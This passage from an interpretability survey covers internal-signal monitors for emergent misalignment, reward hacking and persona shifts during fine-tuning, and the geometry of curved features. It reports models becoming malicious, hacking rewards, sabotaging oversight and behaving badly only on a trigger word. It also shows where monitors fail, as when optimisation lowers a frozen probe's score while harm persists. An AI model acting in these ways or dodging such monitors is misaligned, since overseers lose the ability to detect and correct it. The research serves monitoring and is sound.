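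To see when the signal could influence the output, the researchers pushed the activations towards a different task. They applied the probe-guided push whenever the probe's choice differed from the model's answer, even when that answer was correct. The table shows how many errors each kind of push corrected in Pythia-1.4B.

| Training step | Errors | Push towards correct task | Push towards probe's choice | Random push |
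|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

At step 1,000, even a push towards the correct task did little more than a random one. By step 8,000, a push towards the correct task corrected 80% of the errors, so the rest of the network could already respond to the signal. A push towards the task chosen by the probe corrected only 19% of the errors at step 8,000 and 64% at the end of training. Much of this later gain may come from the probe choosing better, but the saved totals aren't enough to confirm this, and the intervention was also at different layers at different checkpoints. At step 8,000, the probe-guided push slightly lowered overall accuracy, from 25.5% to 23.8%, because it also made some correct answers wrong.

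Fine-tuning can change the signal and the behaviour together. In OLMo-2 7B, SFT cut errors on the memory task from 194 to 58 in 400 trials, and the probe's accuracy rose from 79% to 95%. DPO and reinforcement learning then changed the number of errors very little.

A model's behavior can also change without a detected change in the probe's score. In a version of OLMo-3 7B trained with reinforcement learning on coding problems, recall with ten pairs fell from 0.590 to 0.510 over 2,400 steps, while a refitted probe showed no detected trend. A developer watching only the probe would have missed the decline. The evidence for this difference is weak, though. With 300 trials per checkpoint, the fall in recall is only about twice its standard error if the trials are independent. The comparison also used only five checkpoints, so a rank-correlation test can reach the usual 5% significance level only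 if the scores rise or fall consistently from each checkpoint to the next. The probe's score could therefore have declined somewhat without the test detecting it.

Probe accuracy did decline in another set of measurements from reinforcement learning on code. The accuracy of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell from 0.864 to 0.792, so the information itself had become harder to read. The accuracy of a probe fitted to the base model and left unchanged fell further, to 0.714.

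## Can internal signals warn of a change in behaviour during fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour far outside that task. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This effect, which they called emergent misalignment, has become the main test case for internal warnings because researchers can produce it easily and a developer who read the training data would not expect it.

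Ordinary measures of training progress can miss a change in behaviour. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on answers to everyday questions about health, careers and car maintenance. In one dataset an "evil" character gave the answers, and in another the answers were simply wrong. Training on the evil answers made the models broadly malicious but barely changed their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Training on the wrong answers lowered the scores but produced almost no malice.

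The direct way to detect a change in behaviour is to ask every checkpoint a set of questions and have another model grade the responses. This is slow, and it finds only the behaviour that the questions bring out. Measuring an internal signal could be faster, or it could give an earlier warning. "Earlier" can mean at a lower share of bad training data, at an earlier training step, or at an earlier point in a response, and evidence for one of these isn't evidence for the others.

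### A latent for a toxic persona

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance or any of five other subjects made it misaligned, as insecure code did. Fine-tuning on correct advice did not. (Su and colleagues took their wrong answers from the same work, so the smaller models seem to have been less susceptible.) Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model.

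To see what had changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on its activations for pretraining text. They kept this dictionary frozen and used it as follows:

1. Run 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning, and rank the latents by how much their average activation rose. Keep 1,000 candidates.
2. Add each candidate's decoder direction to the original model's activations, and look for latents that make it misaligned while leaving at least 90% of its responses coherent.
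3. Subtract the same directions in the misaligned models, and check that the misalignment decreases.
4. Read the texts on which the remaining latents are most active.

The latent with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and it also responded to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" latent. Several others in the top ten responded to sarcasm or to satirical bad advice. The researchers' explanation is that the model learns many characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning strengthens a bad one because this makes wrong answers more likely, which lowers the loss. Strengthening that character would also bring out the rest of its behaviour.

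The steering tests show that this link is causal. They also show that misalignment has several parts. Steering along the toxic persona latent made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not produce more factual errors, while steering along a latent for sarcasm and satire did produce them.

The toxic persona latent separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. This is partly due to selection, because Wang and colleagues had ranked the latents by their average rise in activation in nine of the misaligned models. A better test used datasets of 6,000 examples that mixed good and bad responses in different proportions.

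| | Insecure code | Wrong health advice |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bad data at which the latent was clearly more active | 5% | 5% |
| Share at which the test questions revealed misalignment | 75% | 25% |

The researchers fine-tuned a separate model on each mixture and measured it afterwards. The latent rose at a smaller share of bad data than the misaligned behaviour did, but we can't tell from this experiment whether it also rises earlier within one training run. The models with 5% bad data showed no misalignment on the test, so flagging them would be a false alarm if the aim is to detect misbehaviour, but correct if the aim is to find contaminated data.

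One model that had learned to cheat on coding problems scored 0% for misalignment on the main test's 44 questions, but its toxic persona latent was more active than before. Other tests found that this model was more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

The search began with questions known to bring out the bad behaviour, which a developer looking for an unforeseen problem wouldn't have. When Wang and colleagues instead ranked latents by how much they changed on the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. But a developer would have to read all 100 descriptions and recognise the ones that matter. The researchers also point out that their fine-tuning was brief, and that longer training might change the model too much for a frozen SAE.

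### Following a fixed direction

A persona vector is simpler to track than a dictionary of latents, and Chen and colleagues proposed persona vectors partly for this purpose. A developer computes the vector for a trait such as "evil" on the original model, then measures how far each checkpoint's activations have moved along it.

As during pretraining, changes in what the model writes get mixed up with changes in how it represents text. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) separates them. Let h₀(r) be the original model's average activation for a response r, and h₁(r) the fine-tuned model's. If the two models write r₀ and r₁, one way to split the total change is

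h₁(r₁) − h₀(r₀) = [h₀(r₁) − h₀(r₀)] + [h₁(r₁) − h₀(r₁)]

The first bracket compares two texts with the weights held fixed, and the second compares two sets of weights on the same text. If nearly all of the change comes from the first bracket, the vector mostly measures the text of the model's responses, and grading those responses with a language model might work as well.

The name of a direction can also be misleading. In the same work, one fine-tuned model moved 1.5 standard deviations along "evil", but moved further along "impolite" (2.4) and "apathetic" (2.1) and about as far along "humorous" (1.6). The model may have become blunter rather than malicious. The "sycophantic" direction barely distinguished responses that mainly pushed back against the user from those that didn't push back at all, with an AUROC of 0.57. The researchers therefore treat the names as labels for measurements,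 not as psychological findings.

### Seven traits at every checkpoint

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built a monitor that reads the model's activations before the model writes anything. It uses seven directions, one each for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. Each direction is the difference between the mean activations at the last input token under system prompts that encourage the trait and under ones that discourage it, rescaled to length 1. They computed the directions once, on the original model.

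At each checkpoint k, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, such as a request to explain backpropagation or a question about its favourite music. They averaged the last-token activations to get h̄(k) and computed one coordinate per trait:

xₜ(k) = (h̄(k) − h̄(0)) · dₜ / ‖h̄(0)‖

Here dₜ is the direction for trait t. Dividing by the length of the original average activation makes the coordinate comparable between models, whose activations differ in size by a factor of about 80. If that length is 50 and the harmlessness reading falls from 6 to 1, the coordinate is −0.1.

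A regressor then predicted the rate of misaligned responses from the seven coordinates. To measure the actual rate, the researchers asked each checkpoint 72 questions and had GPT-4o grade the answers. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its gradable answers were misaligned, which means at least five answers when all 72 are gradable. With that many answers, chance alone would typically move the measured rate about 2.8 points above or below a true rate of 6%, so labels near the threshold are unreliable.

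The researchers fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Each run used 1,000 examples and produced 13 checkpoints. The researchers fitted one regressor per model on runs with four datasets: insecure code, a mixture with some harmful requests, bad medical advice, and harmless mathematics. They tested the regressors on runs with three other datasets: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with sinister associations. The test runs produced 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous.

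| What the monitor reads | Regressor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven traits | Ridge | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| "Evil" persona vector | Ridge | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Total change in the average activation | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| 256 SAE latents | Ridge | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
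| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which splits the data by whether a coordinate is above some value. It did better than ridge regression, which suggests that the relation between the coordinates and misalignment isn't a straight line. The persona vector missed few dangerous checkpoints but flagged a quarter of the safe ones. With a random forest, the persona vector flagged only 8.4% of the safe checkpoints but missed 14.7% of the dangerous ones. Noise may explain part of the persona vector's disadvantage, because Nghiem and colleagues averaged it over 20 prompts instead of 115.

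The result for this SAE is weak evidence about SAEs in general. It had only 256 latents, fewer than the 3,584 or 4,096 entries of an activation, and took seconds to train. The researchers also encoded the average activation instead of averaging each latent over the prompts, which can reduce an active latent to zero. Suppose that, before the ReLU, a latent's value is 5 on one prompt and −1 on nine others. Applying the ReLU to each prompt and then averaging gives 0.5, but encoding the average activation gives −0.4, which the ReLU turns into 0. Even so, with a different regressor, the SAE latents reached an AUROC of 0.975. They ranked the checkpoints well but still missed 41.9% of dangerous ones, because the predicted rates were too low for the fixed threshold.

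### Is it misalignment or just change?

Fine-tuning moved the seven trait coordinates mostly along one line, towards less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. This line accounted for 78.6% of the variance between the calibration runs, including harmless ones. Distance along it alone was a fair warning signal but missed 18.9% of dangerous checkpoints. Two Llama runs that had moved equally far had misalignment rates of 4.0% and 29.2%, and only the pattern across all seven traits distinguished them.

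The choice of traits seems to matter. Seven random directions missed 43.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven directions for unrelated properties such as formality, humour and warmth missed 36.9%. But seven traits aren't essential, since honesty alone missed only 2.8%. The traits that contributed most also differed from model to model. Nghiem and colleagues therefore advise treating the coordinates as one joint description, not as seven separate measurements of character.

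The paper's best evidence comes from a matched experiment. GPT-4o wrote a safe answer to every prompt in a dataset of reckless advice about extreme sports, and each model was fine-tuned once on the reckless answers and once on the safe ones. The reckless answers produced misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, while the safe ones produced at most 0.5%. In Llama, the safe answers moved the coordinates 72% as far as the reckless ones did, yet the monitor flagged only 0.9% of safe checkpoints across all the models. It missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones, all close to the 6% boundary. So the monitor responds to the content of the training data and not just to the amount of training.

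### Does the alarm come first?

In four of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before measured misalignment crossed 6%. It came at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and afterwards in the other four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. Because the checkpoints were ten steps apart, an alarm at the same checkpoint could have come a few steps before the crossing, but not long before it.

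Some results suggest that the alarm can give advance warning. All five false alarms occurred in runs that later became dangerous, and on risky financial advice the alarm for Llama came ten steps early on average. But the regressor learned to predict the current misalignment rate, so if it is accurate, its prediction should cross the threshold at the same time as the behaviour. To forecast misalignment, researchers would have to train it on the rate at a later checkpoint.

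The monitor's practical benefit is therefore that it takes less work than measuring behaviour, which requires the model to write 72 responses and GPT-4o to grade each one twice. The monitor needs only the activations for 115 prompts, and a developer could run the full test whenever it raises an alarm. Gemini 2.5 Flash also graded the final checkpoints of the 36 test runs and agreed with GPT-4o on which were dangerous, so the labels don't depend on a single grader.

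### How far the monitor transfers

The test datasets were new, but those that produced dangerous checkpoints resembled the calibration data. The sinister number sequences didn't make any model misaligned, so every dangerous test checkpoint came from risky financial advice or subtle misinformation, which are both similar to the bad medical advice used for calibration. When Nghiem and colleagues removed all harmful advice from the calibration data and added the other datasets, including extreme sports, the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints from advice runs. When they also left extreme sports out of the calibration data, it missed 68.0%.

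The monitor then missed every dangerous checkpoint in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Its calibration data now contained three dangerous checkpoints for Llama and none for the other two. A random forest predicts by averaging rates from its training data, so it can't predict a rate higher than the highest in that data. If all the calibration runs stay below 6%, it will never raise an alarm. A developer therefore has to produce some misaligned models to calibrate this monitor.

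Other changes had mixed effects:

- **A new model.** Without any refitting, a random forest calibrated on the four smaller models missed no dangerous checkpoints in Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, but all of them in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. Calibration on the larger Qwen's own runs reduced this to 16.4%.
- **Training all the weights.** The AUROC was still at least 0.92, but the monitor missed more than a fifth of dangerous checkpoints at the old threshold.
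- **Longer training.** Harmless fine-tuning for 626 steps moved the models so far that an alarm based only on distance along the main line flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. Adding a long harmless run to the calibration data and taking the number of steps into account mostly solved this.
- **A misaligned starting point.** The monitor failed on models that were already misaligned before the new fine-tuning began, and recalibration didn't make it reliable.

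A model can also behave badly only on certain inputs. Su and colleagues fine-tuned models on 500 malicious responses to prompts that began with a trigger, such as the word "SUDO", and 500 good responses to the same prompts without it. The bad character appeared when the trigger was present and was almost absent otherwise. A monitor run only on neutral prompts might detect very little of this. Nghiem and colleagues say their results don't cover deliberately hidden behaviour.

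### Forecasting side effects before training

The earliest opportunity to warn of a change in behaviour is before fine-tuning starts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, tried to predict which subjects a model would get worse at after training on 817 mathematics problems. They used the fact that worked examples in a prompt can affect a model much as fine-tuning on those examples does.

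Before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the researchers put two worked solutions from the training data in its prompt and found the 100 SAE latents whose activations changed most. After fine-tuning, 57 of these were among the 100 latents that had changed most. With 28,672 latents, two random lists of 100 would share fewer than one on average. The researchers also gave the original model worked examples from other subjects, such as engineering or law, and added up the changes in the same 100 latents. A large total means the subject relies on latents that fine-tuning is likely to alter.

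Across subjects, this score correlated above 0.7 with the size of the change in test results in three models. In Qwen, the engineering result fell by 9.8 points and the law result by only 0.2. Predictions directly from activations showed no meaningful correlation. But Zhang and colleagues evaluated the score only on the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, and leaving out those in the middle tends to raise a correlation. The score also predicts only the size of a change, not whether it is a gain or a loss.

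The method didn't carry over to reinforcement learning, where there are no model answers to put in the prompt. The predicted latents overlapped much less with those that changed, and the correlation was low. The correlation was strong again when the researchers used the latents that had actually changed, but these could be identified only after training. The researchers were also predicting exam results rather than misalignment. To forecast misalignment this way, they would have to know which latents matter for it, as Wang and colleagues did for the toxic persona.

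### Reading reward hacking as the model writes

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task as intended. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) looked for it token by token. They fine-tuned versions of Falcon3-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on data with 0%, 5%, 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% reward-hacking examples. They trained SAEs on several layers and a logistic probe on each layer's latents, using only the 0% and 100% versions. Their monitor averages the probes' probabilities over the tokens and layers and flags a response if the average is at least 0.5.

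For every family, the average reading rose with the share of reward-hacking data, including in the mixed versions that the probes were not trained on. The table compares the monitor's decisions with GPT-4o's judgement of each response. F1 combines precision P and recall R in one number, 2PR/(P + R).

| Reward-hacking examples | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
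| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

F1 ignores correctly cleared responses, so a monitor can score highly without distinguishing hacks from other responses. If GPT-4o found reward hacking in 80% of the responses, for example, a monitor that flagged every response would have a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89. The probes were also trained on labels that recorded which version of the model had produced the activations, not whether the particular response was a hack, so they may partly detect the style of the fine-tuning data.

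When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, the timing of the monitor's score differed between model families. In Llama, the score started high and then declined. In Qwen, it rose towards the end. In Falcon, it rose late with 5% or 10% reward-hacking data and was more even with higher shares. The monitor scores the reasoning separately from the answer, so it can flag a response before the final answer appears. When a model answers directly, the monitor averages over the whole answer, so the score is available only once the answer is complete. Stopping a model partway through its reasoning would require a threshold for unfinished text, which would work at different points in Llama and Qwen.

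In the Llama and Falcon versions trained with 5% or 10% reward-hacking data, the signal was stronger when the model reasoned first than when it answered directly. In Qwen, the difference was small or reversed. The signal stayed low throughout in versions trained without such data. Wilhelm and colleagues interpret this as extra reasoning amplifying an existing tendency.

### When the signal becomes a training target

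None of these studies used the readings to influence training, but a developer could also reward a model for good readings. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) did this with probes for harmfulness and dishonesty. At each step, the model wrote responses, the probes scored their activations, and training pushed the scores towards the harmless or honest side. A penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary requests. The harmfulness experiments used Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals the researchers had removed, and the honesty experiments used Qwen3-14B.

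Optimisation can lower a probe's reading while the behaviour persists. The outcome depended on what happened to the probe during training:

| Treatment of the probe | What happened to harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Frozen: the original probe stays in use throughout | The training loss fell to zero, but the harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 |
| Continuously updated: after each step, the probe trains further on the model's current activations | The score fell substantially |
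| Retrained: after each step, a new probe replaces the old one | About the same as with continuous updating |

The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a response helps with a harmful request. Because the two kinds of refitting gave similar results, the researchers conclude that refitting matters more than how it is done. During training, the direction of the refitted probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees, so the original direction had become a poor guide to harmfulness.

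Continuous updating also made Qwen3-14B more honest. On a test of whether the model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes. The model's responses stayed coherent, and it often challenged false premises it had previously accepted.

The improvement in harmfulness was less satisfactory. The models refused outright in at most 1% of responses. When asked how to make a bomb, the Llama model gave a recipe for "bomb" chicken fajitas. Many other responses, especially from Mistral, were broken text. The probe could penalise harmful content, but the objective did not specify what a good answer was.

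Critics fear that training on internal signals will ruin them for monitoring. To test this, the researchers fitted new linear probes to the trained models. For harmfulness, the new probes' AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models, and for dishonesty it stayed at 0.98 or above. AUROC also stayed high for the models trained against frozen probes, which still behaved harmfully, so new probes could find information that the old ones missed.

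Because the labelled responses in this test came from existing datasets, the new probes showed only that the trained models could still represent the difference between harmful and harmless texts written by others. A monitor, however, has to read what a model represents while it writes its own responses. On the harder test of honesty under pressure, new dishonesty probes reached an AUROC of only 0.69 to 0.72, but the AUROC had been no higher than 0.73 before training.

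## What if the signal does not lie along a straight line?

A projection onto one direction can miss a property that the network represents clearly. Some features span several dimensions, and a few linear readings together recover them. Others lie on a curve or surface, and the position on it determines the meaning. A network can also encode a property in the length of a vector, or in how two variables combine, and then no linear reading recovers it. These cases can overlap, as with the days of the week, which lie on a curve but can each be located on it with two linear readings.

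### Two circles with the same centre

Suppose activations from harmless inputs are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and those from harmful inputs around a circle of radius 2, with both circles centred at (0, 0). The two groups have the same average, so the difference-of-means direction is zero. The best weights for a logistic probe are also zero, because rotating the circles doesn't change them. Each coordinate has zero covariance with the label, so the lasso drops both coordinates.

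Along any direction, a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one half the time, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. The readings still differ in their spread. Harmless ones run from −1 to 1 and harmful ones from −2 to 2, so a threshold just above 1 flags about a third of the harmful inputs and none of the harmless ones. The squared length does much better:

r² = x₁² + x₂²

The sum x₁² + x₂² is 1 for every harmless input and 4 for every harmful one, so a threshold of 2.5 separates them. This test is linear in the squares, so a lasso can find it if given x₁² and x₂² as extra columns.

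Interactions cause the same difficulty. Let x₁ be 1 if a claim is true and −1 if it is false, and let x₂ be 1 if the model agrees with the claim and −1 if it disagrees. The model is wrong whenever the signs differ. If all four combinations are equally common, neither variable alone predicts errors, but the product x₁x₂ is −1 when the model is wrong and 1 when it is right.

### Days and months on a circle

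The best-known curved features in language models are circles. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. A location might split into latitude and longitude, which can vary independently. The breed of a dog splits into one feature per breed, because a dog has only one breed. A feature that doesn't split in either way is irreducible.

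A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates depend on each other, however the axes are rotated. A point at angle θ has the coordinates cos θ and sin θ. If cos θ is 1, sin θ must be 0, and if cos θ is 0, sin θ must be 1 or −1.

Engels and colleagues looked for such features by grouping SAE latents with similar decoder directions, rebuilding the activations from one group at a time, and examining the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, three groups formed circles, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century. They ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 groups on a score for irreducibility. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The radius varied with the strength of the feature, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

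The researchers then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" to test whether they use the circles. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, so having the circles didn't enable it to do the task.

In an experiment on Mistral and Llama, a probe mapped the activation for the starting day or month to a point on a circle. The researchers moved that point to a different day or month and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they moved the point to arbitrary places in the plane, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle. The experiment shows that the circle is sufficient for the answer, but it doesn't rule out that the models normally use other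 copies of the information too, because averaging the rest of the activation removes them.

The circle from the SAE was also more robust across layers than the one from the labelled probe. The researchers fitted both circles at layer 8 of Mistral and measured the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so more negative values mean a stronger effect. The probe's circle did slightly better at layer 8 (−2.58 against −2.01), but at layer 6 it had no useful effect (0.03), while the SAE's circle still gave −2.32.

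Engels and colleagues agree that these features are linear in the broader sense, because each lies in a small linear subspace. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, a direction that points at Wednesday gives a reading of 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and less for the others. A threshold of 0.8 therefore detects Wednesday, but distinguishing Tuesday from Thursday requires a second direction. No linear probe in this plane can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days, because a straight line can only cut off days that are next to one another.

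It is unclear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues found few that they could interpret, and couldn't tell whether there were no others, the others had more than two dimensions, or their search had missed them.

### Onion representations

Each circular feature can still have its own subspace. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a network that stores several items in the same subspace at different magnitudes. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. A GRU is an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a single vector, which it updates as it reads.

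A two-symbol version shows the principle. Let A be (1, 0) and B be (0, 1), and let the network add the first symbol at full size and the second at a tenth of it:

| Sequence | Stored vector |
|---|---|
| A, A | (1.1, 0) |
| A, B | (1, 0.1) |
| B, A | (0.1, 1) |
| B, B | (0, 1.1) |

The first symbol is easy to read because the first coordinate is above 0.5 only when that symbol is A. No linear probe can read the second symbol, because all four vectors lie on one straight line and the second symbol alternates along it. A decoder has to read the first symbol, subtract its contribution, and then read the second symbol from what remains. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the decoder peels off one layer at a time.

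To test for it, they edited one symbol in the stored vector and checked whether the network then produced the edited sequence. They tried three kinds of edit. In the first, they looked for a separate linear subspace for each position, and in the second, for a subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols. In the third, they added the difference between the new and old symbols' vectors, scaled to fit the position.

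| Size of the vector | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Only the onion edit worked on the smallest networks. An ordinary linear probe couldn't decode their sequences, and neither could a small neural network that predicted all positions at once. But a probe that removed one symbol at a time was 98% accurate, which suggests that even a nonlinear probe can fail if it has the wrong structure.

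The larger networks had enough space for linear subspaces and used them. The onion edit also worked on these networks, which shows that a successful edit doesn't identify a unique encoding. Csordás and colleagues studied only GRUs and didn't test whether transformers form onions. The scheme also suits only tasks that require reading items back in order, because the decoder must remove the outer layers before it can read an inner one.

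### How SAEs break a curve into tiles

Each SAE latent is a single direction, so an SAE needs several latents to represent a curve. A manifold is a curve, a surface or a similar shape with more dimensions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved shapes for ages, temperatures, colours and days in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation gradually from one value to another, the model's predictions changed smoothly.

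An SAE could capture such a shape with a small, fixed group of latents that span its subspace and are active all along it. It could also tile the shape, with each latent active on only one stretch. Bhalla and colleagues call this shattering when the stretches barely overlap, and dilution when many redundant latents overlap.

The SAE's training loss can reward tiling. Suppose four latents point right, up, left and down, and an activation lies on a circle of radius 1, halfway between right and up. Reconstructing it requires two latents with values of 0.71 each, so the absolute values add up to 1.41. A single latent pointing straight at the activation would need a value of only 1. Adding latents around the circle therefore lowers the sparsity penalty, even though two dimensions are enough to describe every point.

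Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama and looked for the smallest group of latents that could rebuild each shape. Each group needed many more latents than the shape had dimensions, which indicates dilution. For calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit, so they became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. In artificial data with known shapes, capture worked best when the SAE kept about four latents per input and became worse with more or fewer.

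Tiling could also use up latents that would otherwise represent rarer features. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025), the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, an SAE with N latents discovers a number of features proportional to

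N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the exponent is 0.8, so using ten times as many latents finds only 6.3 times as many features. In one simulation, a single very common manifold took up so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million found only 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way. In their tests on artificial shapes, tiling stopped early when the points also varied in distance from the centre, as they do on the cones in GPT-2. The results from Llama show that some tiling happens, but not that it crowds out other features.

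### Bracket depth and place cells

Place cells are neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. Following earlier work on how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters, Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for latents that similarly activate at particular values of an ordered quantity. One quantity they used was bracket depth, the number of brackets open at a given point in a text, which ranged from 0 to 10.

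In layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B, one latent was active only at depth 0, one rose steadily with depth, and one peaked at the greatest depth. A latent counted as selective if its peak was more than three times its mean. At each model's best layer, 15 of the top 20 latents were selective in the 2B model and 9 of 20 in the 9B model. The pattern was weaker for indentation in code and for rows in a table. For number size, none of the top 20 latents rose or fell steadily.

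The evidence that bracket depth forms a curve is weaker than these latents suggest. Bassi and Tomar examined only the average activation at each depth. More than 90% of the variance between those averages lay along one direction, but depths 2 to 10 had almost the same average direction, while depth 0 had a different one. A model that distinguished only "no open brackets" from "some open brackets" could produce the same result. Their probe for depth was at least 99% accurate on its training data but only 53% to 57% accurate on new data.

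They also replaced the three main directions of variation with those from a token at a different depth. In Gemma 2 2B, this lowered the probe's accuracy by 34 points, while replacing three random directions lowered it by 0.2 points. The probe therefore depends on those directions, but the researchers didn't test whether the model's own output does.

### What tiling does to selection and tracking

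Tiling makes a short list of latents misleading. Suppose bracket depth takes the values 0 to 7 equally often, and each of eight latents has an activation of 1 at one depth and 0 elsewhere. The latent for depth 7 explains 33% of the variance in depth, and so does the latent for depth 0. The latents for depths 3 and 4 each explain less than 1%. As its penalty falls, a lasso therefore picks the latents for the two ends first and those for the middle last, if at all. The resulting list looks like two separate features, "no brackets" and "deep nesting", although the network may represent one continuous quantity. (Tiles that overlap add the problem of correlated variables.)

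Following one latent through training is just as risky. Suppose eight latents tile a circle, each covering an eighth of it. If further SAE training shifts every tile by half its width, the correlation between a latent's old and new activity drops to 0.43, although the circle in the network hasn't moved. A latent can also stop activating because the inputs changed, as a latent for Tuesday might in texts about weekends. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that different but equally good tilings may explain some of the differences between SAEs trained from different starting points.

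Steering with one tile can move the activation off the curve. If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees, then Thursday is at 154 degrees. Adding Thursday's direction at strength 1 to the activation for Monday gives a point at 77 degrees, halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday and less than half as far from the centre as any day. To reach Thursday, one also has to subtract Monday's direction.

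Tracking the whole group of latents is safer, by measuring either the subspace they span or the shape they rebuild together. However, the group can be hard to find. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the similarity of their decoder directions, but latents at opposite ends of a curve may point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead used an Ising model, a statistical model from physics that assigns each pair of latents a coupling after accounting for all the others. The coupling is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, as latents that cover neighbouring pieces of a curve do.

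The researchers compared five measures of similarity on only nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperatures, so the test was very small. Ising couplings and a simpler measure of how often two latents are active together separated the three groups most clearly, while similarity of decoder directions failed to separate them. Using the Ising method, the researchers also found a previously unknown group related to uncertainty in scientific measurements, but they describe this kind of grouping as a workaround until better tools exist.

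### Probes for curved signals

If researchers know the shape of a feature, they can fit a probe for that shape. Engels and colleagues used a circular probe, which predicts cos θ and sin θ with two linear readings that together give the angle. They first reduced each activation to its five main directions of variation, so the probe had only ten weights to fit. Having so few weights limits overfitting, but the method requires labels with a known order and a correct guess about the shape.

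A polynomial probe doesn't need to know the shape. With 3,584 entries in an activation, as in Qwen2.5-7B, there are about 6.4 million different squares and products of pairs. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, avoid fitting a separate weight for each one. The second-degree version of their probe is

s = w₀ + w·h + Σᵣ λᵣ (uᵣ·h)²

where h is the activation and each uᵣ is a learned direction. With 64 directions, the squared part has about 229,000 weights for an activation of that size. The two circles need only two directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with λ = 1 for each, w = 0 and w₀ = −2.5. Higher degrees add cubes, fourth powers and so on. Oldfield and colleagues fit the linear part first, freeze it, and then fit one degree at a time, so a monitor can stop after the linear part when the answer is already clear.

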